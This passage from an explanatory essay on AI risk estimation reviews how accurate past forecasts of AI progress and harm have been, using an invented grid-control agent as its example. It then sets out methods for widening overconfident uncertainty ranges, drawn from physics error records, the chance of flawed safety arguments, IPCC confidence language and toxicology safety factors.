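An analyst can also ask why the estimate might be wrong. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tried this in 1980 with general-knowledge questions. People who wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong became better calibrated, but writing down a reason it might be right didn't help. This step takes almost no effort, so it is worth including. However, it is much easier to think of objections to an answer about geography than to think of ways an unfamiliar AI system might fail.

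Asking experts what would happen if an AI could do a certain task removes one source of uncertainty, because they don't have to guess how good next year's AI will be. Once the model exists, the analyst looks up the estimate that matches its capabilities. Both SaferAI studies work this way, but nobody has yet checked their estimates against what criminals did with such models.

Another practical problem is that real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues used a ranking of 47 security tasks, and the best system they had results for solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They converted this to a level at which a model can solve the first 14 tasks and none of the others, which describes a rather different system. Experts also disagreed about what a level implies outside the test. Some thought an AI good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom,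 while others saw no reason to expect it.

The most direct way to deal with an incomplete list is to add an item for "unlisted causes", but experiments suggest that people estimate its share badly. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each one caused the failure. People assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed three major causes from the list, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. Car mechanics made the same kind of mistake. People seem to treat a list as more or less complete because they were given it.

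An analyst should therefore be wary of asking the grid experts for this number. A better source is the record of how much earlier risk assessments missed, such as the scale that Benjamin and colleagues drew mostly from spaceflight. The formulas in the December 2025 methodology include a term for unlisted routes to harm, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first version simple. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but the totals then leave out the risks that a novelty adjustment is supposed to cover.

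Some threats are too new for these methods. For example, the current number of attacks by amateur hackers on uranium-processing plants is assumed to be zero, so estimating the percentage by which AI would increase them gives no useful answer. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

One option, proposed by Carpenter and colleagues, is to have some people write scenarios and insurance underwriters price them. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Writing scenarios moves events out of the last group. The proposal is modelled on an exercise in which American insurers must estimate their losses from a specific terrorist attack that has never happened. In the scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta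 at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with a given wind speed and direction. That is enough detail for an insurer to look up which of the affected buildings and workers it covers.

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart makes sense, because someone who has spent weeks on a scenario may come to believe in it, but it may not be enough. Tversky and Kahneman found in the early 1980s that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a diplomatic break between the United States and the Soviet Union when the question included a Soviet invasion of Poland as the cause. An added detail can't make an event more likely, but it makes the story easier to believe. Carpenter and colleagues expect detail to lower estimates at least sometimes, by showing how much would have to go wrong. They base this on a mathematical model, and until someone tries the method on AI risks, it is best used to find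 scenarios that the other methods have missed.

### Five experts on the grid agent

Suppose the grid company uses the IDEA protocol to get estimates from three power engineers and two people who test AI agents. The table shows their second estimates, with every range converted to a 90% interval.

| Expert (invented numbers) | Low end | Best guess | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three engineers | 0.3% | 1% | 2.5% |
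| Each of the two AI testers | 0.8% | 3.5% | 15% |
| Average of all five | 0.5% | 2% | 7.5% |

The group's estimate is 2%, with a 90% range from 0.5% to 7.5%. The central estimate is lower than the builders' 3%, and the agent seems comfortably within the board's 5% limit.

But none of the five believes that the risk is 2%. If the board uses averages, the engineers' estimates come to about 1.1%, which passes, and the testers' to about 5.2%, which fails. Drawing at random from the five experts, as SaferAI does, gives a wider range of roughly 0.35% to 9.7%. The result also depends on the guest list. With two engineers and three testers, the high end of the averaged range would have been 10% instead of 7.5%. (The averages and the random draws again assume lognormal distributions.)

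It is also worth checking why the engineers agreed. In the first round they gave 0.5%, 1% and 2%, but after the most senior of them had spoken, all three gave 1%. An analyst can ask each engineer to write down the reason for their second answer. If the reason is a fact about the protective equipment, the agreement is some evidence for the 1% estimate. If it is only that a respected colleague said 1%, the first-round answers are a better guide to how uncertain the engineers are.

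The two camps disagree about whether good behaviour in a simulated storm predicts good behaviour in a real one. The company has records of two real ice storms from the years when the AI model only gave advice. It could get a little evidence on this by feeding those readings to the agent, with no connection to the grid, and letting the engineers and the testers examine the commands the agent would have sent.

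## How accurate past forecasts of new AI capabilities have been

The five experts' forecasts for the grid agent differ, and nobody can check them until the agent has run for a year. But an analyst can already compare some older forecasts of AI progress with what happened, to judge how large experts' errors tend to be and whether they tend to be in the same direction.

A single probability is hard to score, because someone who gave 10% to an event that then happened may just have been unlucky. A set of ranges is easier to check, because an analyst can count how many contained the outcome.

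### Test scores that arrived early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks from the forecasting company Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. A Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the forecast for 2022 was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than forecast on one benchmark, which tested whether models could still recognise images altered to fool them.

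The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists or "superforecasters", people with excellent results in earlier tournaments on world events. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to what AI systems went on to achieve, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

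| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances of doing at least this well, only the superforecasters' olympiad forecast was below 5%, which would put that result outside their 90% range. The forecasters had allowed for a lot of uncertainty, but all four results were higher than they expected. Better language models raised all the scores together, so the four misses are closer to one big miss than to four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the chance of four results at least this high would have been about 1 in 500 by the specialists' forecasts and about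 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions suited the formulas because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median did not clearly beat the trend formula.

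### A survey that asked for ranges

The best evidence about ranges comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reports the results of a survey asking 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

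| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
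| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Taking the five benchmarks together, 81% of the 684 ranges contained the outcome, which is almost exactly what calibrated forecasters would achieve. For the two questions about the wider world, the share was 65%. (The OSWorld share may be a little too high, because Epoch AI first scored that question against a result of 66.3%.)

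This is a much better record than the one from 2022, and it shows that the ranges in forecasts of AI progress don't have to be too narrow. But the task was easier, since the forecasters were looking only a year ahead, and they already expected fast progress. Fewer than four in ten gave a range. The hundreds of ranges they gave also covered the same seven outcomes, so they amount to only seven tests.

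The revenue forecasts were too low for two reasons. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below actual revenue.

Doing well in one year's survey did not guarantee accurate forecasts the next year. Cotra, who came third of the 421, published new forecasts on 14 January 2026. About a month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she judged her software engineering forecasts "much too conservative".

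### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly survey of a standing panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About half of the total variation in their forecasts comes from the uncertainty each expert reports, and the other half comes from disagreement between experts. A single expert's forecast would therefore show only about half of this variation.

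Few of the panel's questions have answers yet, but on two, AI soon reached or nearly reached the central forecast. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected, but a reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved a combined total of three.

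In April 2026 the panel began forecasting METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The increase, 18 days after the survey opened, was more than four-fifths of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

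The panel has also made longer-range forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which mathematicians had solved one by 2025. That summer, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance and another quarter giving 10% or less.

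A forecast can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the event itself. Some panellists gave low numbers for 2027 partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks about an AI that works alone and has its proof published in a journal, so a proof found jointly by a mathematician and an AI would not count. The median forecast was 2035.

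Even people who study forecasting have misjudged AI progress. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, which is weaker than showing that the scores are equal.

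### Forecasts that ran too fast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and then surpassing people within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened, and put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, a change that the scenario expected to take 12 months would take 16 to 18. This is a small error for such an extreme forecast. But both men helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own predictions, and other ways of averaging the results gave figures from 58% to 84%.

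Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. AI company leaders expected progress slightly too early, and Todd suggests interpreting "six months" from them as six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

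The forecasts that most overestimated the speed of AI progress were about AI replacing people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton's forecast is one of four that were wrong among the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The site picks the most attention-grabbing public predictions, so their 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

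Driverless cars have a similar history. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing service by 2021, but the self-driving company it backed closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Its robotaxi service began in 2025 with a handful of cars, each carrying a safety monitor. The median expert on the institute's panel now expects driverless cars to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

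Hinton and the carmakers were predicting more than what AI would be able to do. A model that reads scans well still has to fit into a hospital where radiologists also advise other doctors and carry legal responsibility, and a car has to cope with rare situations that no test drive included. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same split in Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The technical predictions mostly held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not.

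Forecasts of new technology can also be too optimistic. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

### Forecasts of harm

There is much less evidence about how accurate forecasts of harm have been. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimate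 was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, and 0.4% if AI companies and DNA suppliers also adopted strong safeguards in that scenario.

Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecast was off by at least five years, and by their own reasoning the 1.5% estimate already applied.

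But when the institute asked a different group later that year, after o3's result, the median was 0.3% again. This group had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and the question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The changes in people and wording make the comparison imperfect, but it is still a reason to be careful with estimates that depend on a future test result. People may overstate how much the result would change their minds, or fail to notice that the condition has been met.

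The second group also forecast the results of an experiment, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The experiment gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 AI models.

| Share of novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
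|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasts were too high, and the virologists, who knew the most about laboratories, made the least accurate ones. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But chance can't explain the whole error, because about 20 people with AI would have succeeded if the median forecast had been right.

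The virology test and the trial measured different things. Answering questions about a failed experiment is much closer to what language models learn from text than helping a beginner do lab work by hand. The 2025 survey contains a similar contrast. Its median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did. That rating is the company's judgement of what its model could make possible, so the forecast was settled without anyone being harmed.

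No forecast of an AI catastrophe has resolved, and a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence about which forecasters are right. A year without a large outbreak is 99.7% likely if the true chance of one is 0.3% a year, and 98.5% likely if the chance is 1.5%. It would take about 250 years without an outbreak for the evidence to favour the lower number by 20 to 1.

The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the panel's newest published risk forecasts, from May and June 2026. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. One forecast of a more ordinary harm, cybercrime, will resolve much sooner. The experts expect Americans to report $25 billion in losses to the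 FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion for 2025.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

In the tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks, so short-term accuracy gives a board little help in choosing among those estimates.

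The test was weak because the average scores of the tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. When scores are that close, luck accounts for much of the ranking, and a real link between accuracy and long-term views would be hard to detect. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected AI to outdo people at everything by 2030 also scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The 15 most accurate forecasters of the laboratory trial put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, a small difference given how widely individuals disagreed. Governments therefore can't yet use short-term scores to decide whether to believe the tournament's superforecasters or its AI experts, whose median estimates of extinction risk differed by a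 factor of eight. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

### Whether to shift an estimate as well as widen it

Most forecasters have underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. Analysts should therefore raise their central estimate as well as widen the range around it. This bias is probably smaller than the best-known errors suggest, because of how forecasting questions are asked and resolved.

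People write forecasting questions about benchmarks that current models fail, since nobody needs a forecast for a test that models have already mastered. The timing of results matters even more. The panel predicted a 33% coding score by the end of 2030, and one good model could exceed that within weeks, but if the forecast had been too high, nobody could have confirmed it until 2031. Early results will therefore overrepresent cases in which AI progressed faster than forecast. Many questions can also remain open. Of the 111 forecasting questions set in 2019 that Prieto (2023) reviewed in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, only 69 had a clear answer.

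Questions with a fixed date avoid this timing problem. Of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, AI clearly beat the median forecast on two, fell short on one and came very close on the other two. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress by more. I think these results justify shifting forecasts of test performance upward, especially those from people who don't follow AI closely, with a smaller shift for people who already expect rapid progress. Forecasts of adoption or harm have erred in both directions, so it makes sense to widen their ranges but not to shift them upward by default.

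In the grid example, the five experts left out the possibility that criminals might obtain an AI able to hijack the agent during the agent's first year. Suppose they now estimate a 10% chance that such an AI becomes available and a 5% chance that someone then uses it to cause a major outage (these numbers are invented). That adds 0.5 percentage points to their estimate of 2%. Because the 10% is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, the analyst might raise it to 30%, which brings the total to 3.5%. Past errors give no reason to change the 5%, which is a forecast of what people will do with that ability. They also give no reason to raise the original 2%, because faster progress in AI could just as well mean an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

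## Calculating how much wider the range should be

The five experts put the grid agent's risk of causing a major outage at 2%, with a 90% range from 0.5% to 7.5%, leaving aside the chance that criminals hijack it. Forecasts of adoption and harm have been both too high and too low, which is a reason to widen that range but doesn't determine by how much. An analyst can calculate the width from the errors in similar ranges, from the chance that the whole analysis is wrong, or from a factor that a profession has agreed on. Each method needs at least one number based on judgment.

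### Learning from past errors

Physicists publish a measurement together with a standard deviation, which describes its likely error. If errors follow the normal distribution, the true value should be more than two standard deviations away only about 5% of the time. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, checked this by comparing old measurements with later ones that were at least four times as precise. The comparison covered 79 pairs for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetism of atomic nuclei and 76 for the scattering of neutrons. The later value was more than two standard deviations from the earlier one in 15% to 30% of cases. It was more than four away about 5% of the time, which is about 700 times as often as the normal distribution predicts.

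About 200 pairs of routine measurements of uranium in the soil around a former metals plant at Fernald, Ohio, showed a similar pattern of errors. Lawyers in a court case had asked for the repeat tests.

Forecasts were worse. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections with the actual populations in 1985, and US government energy projections with the actual figures for 1990. The energy forecasters were about as overconfident three years ahead as seven years ahead, because their errors were somewhat smaller over three years but their ranges were also narrower.

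Shlyakhter's explanation is that experts get the middle of the range roughly right but understate the standard deviation, by a factor that varies from case to case. A parameter *u* describes how large that factor tends to be. When *u* is 0, the stated standard deviations are correct and errors follow the bell curve. As *u* grows, large errors become much more common. If *u* is at least 1, the chance that the truth lies more than *x* stated standard deviations from the middle, for *x* of about 3 or more, is roughly:

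exp(−*x* / (0.7*u* + 0.6))

A *u* of about 1 fits the measurements, and about 3 fits the energy and population projections. To get a new 90% range, the analyst finds the *x* that leaves a 10% chance of the true value falling outside the range. This *x* is 3.0 when *u* is 1 and 6.2 when *u* is 3, compared with 1.645 for a bell curve. So the analyst multiplies the distance from the middle of the original range to each end by about 1.8 when *u* is 1, or 3.8 when *u* is 3.

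Stretching the grid range in percentages would push its lower end below zero. The analyst can avoid this by converting each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value. On that scale 2% is −3.89 and 7.5% is −2.51, a distance of 1.38. Multiplying this distance by 1.82 gives 2.51, and adding that to −3.89 gives a new upper end of −1.38, or 20%.

| *u* (grid example, invented numbers) | 90% range | Chance that the risk is above 5% | Average |
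|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as the experts gave it | 0.5% to 7.5% | 13% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% to 13% | 20% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% to 20% | 25% | about 5% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 79% | 33% | 12% |

The median is 2% in every row. (The row for 0.5 and the last two columns use the full distribution, because the approximation doesn't cover them.)

### Which record to use

Shlyakhter advises choosing *u* from the data set that most resembles the estimate in question, which raises the reference class problem again. The AI forecasts for 2025 suggest a lower value than the old energy projections do. The ranges for benchmarks needed no widening. For the two questions about the wider world, the 80% ranges contained the outcome 65% of the time, which corresponds to a *u* of about 0.5. But two outcomes are very little evidence, and neither question was about an accident.

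For some forecasts, 3 may also be too low. The population and energy forecasters gave low and high figures without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them, and Shlyakhter assumed 68%. If the forecasters meant 90%, they were even more overconfident than the analysis suggests.

Shlyakhter also dropped cases that missed by more than ten standard deviations, to exclude blunders such as typing errors. That removed 50 of the 164 countries from the population data. As Shlyakhter explains in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, some of the extreme misses came from unexpected migration, so the forecasters had in effect used the wrong model. About a quarter of the energy projections also missed by too much to be included. An analyst who widens a range with *u* = 3 therefore assumes that the new estimate is not one of these extreme misses.

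The opposite mistake is to widen the range twice. An expert who has read about overconfidence may already have given a wide range, which the analyst may then widen again. Shlyakhter recommends calculating the range in the ordinary way first and stating the extra factor separately, so that anyone who disagrees with it can remove it.

### When a range stops being useful

A range of 0.01% to 79% is of almost no use to the board, but width alone doesn't make a range useless. Every range in the table, including the one the experts gave, contains the board's 5% limit, so none of them settles the decision. The chance of exceeding the limit is more useful to the board. It rises from 13% to 33% as *u* goes from 0 to 3, and it would approach 50% if *u* kept growing, where the estimate would no longer help the board judge whether the risk exceeds the limit.

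With *u* = 3, the analyst can still report an informative 50% range, from about 0.4% to 9%. A very wide 90% range is also a good reason to delay the decision and first gather evidence that is easy to collect, such as the agent's responses to the two recorded ice storms.

The choice of *u* is an estimate too, with an error of its own. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, follow this regress mathematically. They start with a bell curve and suppose that its standard deviation could be too high or too low by some percentage, that this percentage could also be wrong, and so on. With an error of 10% at each of five levels, an outcome at least three standard deviations above the middle becomes 2.7 times as likely as before. One at least five standard deviations above becomes 146 times as likely. (The paper prints these figures under an error rate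 of 1%, but they are the results for 10%.)

Small doubts about a range therefore greatly change the estimated probability of extreme outcomes while hardly changing that of ordinary ones. Taleb and Cirillo conclude that forecasts should have fatter tails than the records they are based on. They accept that an analyst has to stop adding levels somewhere, and ask the analyst to admit that the choice of where to stop is subjective.

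### A chance that the analysis is wrong

Shlyakhter's discarded cases need a different treatment, because stretching a range doesn't help much if the model behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

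P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

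In 1999, physicists calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the annual risk they calculated.

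The argument did turn out to have a flaw. The physicists had relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar collisions in nature. But if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had survived by luck could consider the question. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so a flaw in an argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater than it seemed.

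To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues split the argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Some error rates give a rough idea of what to expect:

- In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.
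- In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

Nobody has directly measured the error rate of risk assessments. The closest figure is probably Shlyakhter's estimate that blunders make up 5% to 10% of routine scientific data.

For the grid agent, suppose there is a 10% chance that the experts' whole approach to the problem is wrong, and that the risk would be 20% if so. The combined risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If the 20% is the middle of a range, the top of the overall 90% range also rises, from 7.5% to about 20%.

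The agent still passes, but the result depends on the two invented inputs. It would fail if the chance of a basic mistake were above 17%, or if the risk given a mistake were above 32%. The second input is much harder to defend, because an analyst can look up how often models fail but has to guess the risk if this one does. Ord and colleagues concede that few people have any idea what value to use.

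They also say that the adjustment matters mainly for very low estimates, since a small chance of a flaw in the analysis might raise an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. That holds when flaws are rare. For a first-of-a-kind AI system, the chance of a flaw in the analysis could easily be larger than the estimated risk, in which case even an estimate of several percent can double.

The direction of the change also depends on the estimate. If the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt raises the estimated risk. Doubt about an estimate of 50% could move it either way. At 2% there is far more room above than below, but an analyst who thinks the experts' model exaggerates the danger should use an alternative below 2%.

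A second, independent argument can reduce the chance that the whole estimate rests on a mistake. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three separate reasons why any black holes the collider made would be harmless, so that if one reason failed, the next could still hold. The grid company might get a second argument from engineers who study only the protective equipment and assume nothing about the agent. If each argument has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, there is a 1% chance that both fail. The failures wouldn't be independent if both arguments relied on the same description of an ice storm.

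### Keeping the range but trusting it less

Climate scientists have dealt with overconfident ranges by keeping the range the same and lowering the probability they assign to it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "likely" as at least 66%.

The IPCC's 2013 report used projections from dozens of climate models. In the scenario where greenhouse gases rose fastest, the middle 90% of the models' results put warming by 2081–2100 at 2.6°C to 4.8°C above 1986–2005 levels. Collins, Knutti and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term Climate Change*, called this range only "likely". One reason was that research groups had built the models for many purposes, and nobody had designed the collection to cover everything that could happen. Agreement among the models therefore could not show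 how far all of them might be from the truth.

They also had a second source of evidence. The models' 90% range for the climate's short-term sensitivity to carbon dioxide matched the range the IPCC called "likely" after also considering observations. This sensitivity accounts for most of the uncertainty about temperatures late in the century, so it made sense to call the models' 90% range for temperature "likely" too. For most other quantities, such as rainfall, they had no comparable check and used the spread of the models only as a description of the models.

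Lowering the confidence attached to a range is equivalent to widening it, although readers may not notice. On a bell curve, a 66% range becomes a 90% range when the distance from the middle to each end is multiplied by 1.7. The warming range would then be about 1.8°C to 5.6°C. This is the most widening that "likely" can imply, because the word can also mean a higher confidence, such as 80%. The IPCC's 2007 report instead widened its ranges explicitly, setting them from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it.

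If the grid analyst treats the experts' range as a 66% range, the matching 90% range is about 0.2% to 18%, nearly the same as Shlyakhter's method gives with *u* = 1. The IPCC's approach avoids false precision, because nobody has to turn a vague feeling that the range is too narrow into a figure such as 18%. But it leaves up to a third of the probability outside the range, and the word "likely" doesn't show whether that probability lies above or below, which is what matters most to a board worried about outages.

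The grid company also lacks the second source of evidence, which for Collins and colleagues was observed warming that they could compare with their models. The company has no observations of unattended agents that it could use to check whether 66% is the right level.

### Fixed factors and the case against multiplying them

Toxicologists have a much simpler rule. They find a dose that does little or no harm to laboratory animals and divide it by 100 to get a safe dose for people. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* explains that the 100 combines a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people with another factor of 10 for differences among people. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing by 100 in the 1950s.

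Regulators can add more factors when the data are poor and use smaller ones when the data are good. According to *New approach methodologies (NAMs) for the in vitro assessment of cleaning products*, the US Environmental Protection Agency also considers whether a study was too short, whether even its lowest dose did harm, and whether important studies are missing. *Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A*, on a chemical used as a flame retardant, starts from 25.6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. It divides this by 10 for human variation, by 3 for the difference between species because the starting dose already accounts for part of it, and by 3 again for another shortcoming in the data. Each 3 stands for the square root of 10, so the total factor is 100 and the safe dose is about 0.3 milligrams per kilogram a day.

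Such factors are easy to apply and check. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), classes them as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same answer. Touzet and colleagues found that several industries that face disasters (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) use fixed requirements to rule out unacceptable events and probabilities to estimate the remaining risk.

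The usual objection to multiplying worst cases is that the result is far worse than a worst case. Suppose that the corrections are independent and lognormal, that the typical correction is 1, and that each factor of 10 is large enough 95% of the time. The corrections are then unlikely to all be extreme at once, so to be safe 95% of the time with *n* corrections, a toxicologist needs a total factor of 10 to the power √*n*, not 10 to the power *n*.

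| Number of corrections | Factors multiplied | Factor needed for 95% protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 26 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 172 |

This argument depends on each factor of 10 being a worst case. The alternative is to replace each fixed factor with a distribution, but *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) notes that this requires an accurate distribution for every factor and information about any links between them. Analysts generally assume that the factors are independent and that different kinds of toxicity data are comparable, but nobody has properly tested the second assumption. The choice of distribution can also change the conclusion.

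Shlyakhter found that multiplying upper limits was not too cautious in one case, an estimate of the cancer risk to children who swallow soil containing benzene. Multiplying the cautious values for the amount of benzene, the amount of soil, body weight and the strength of the chemical gave a lifetime risk of about 9 in a billion. A simulation that combined the distributions properly, but widened them with *u* = 1 to allow for unsuspected errors, gave nearly the same value for the 95th percentile. Combining the distributions properly lowered the estimate by about as much as widening them raised it. Shlyakhter calls this a coincidence and warns that multiplying may not be cautious enough in other cases.

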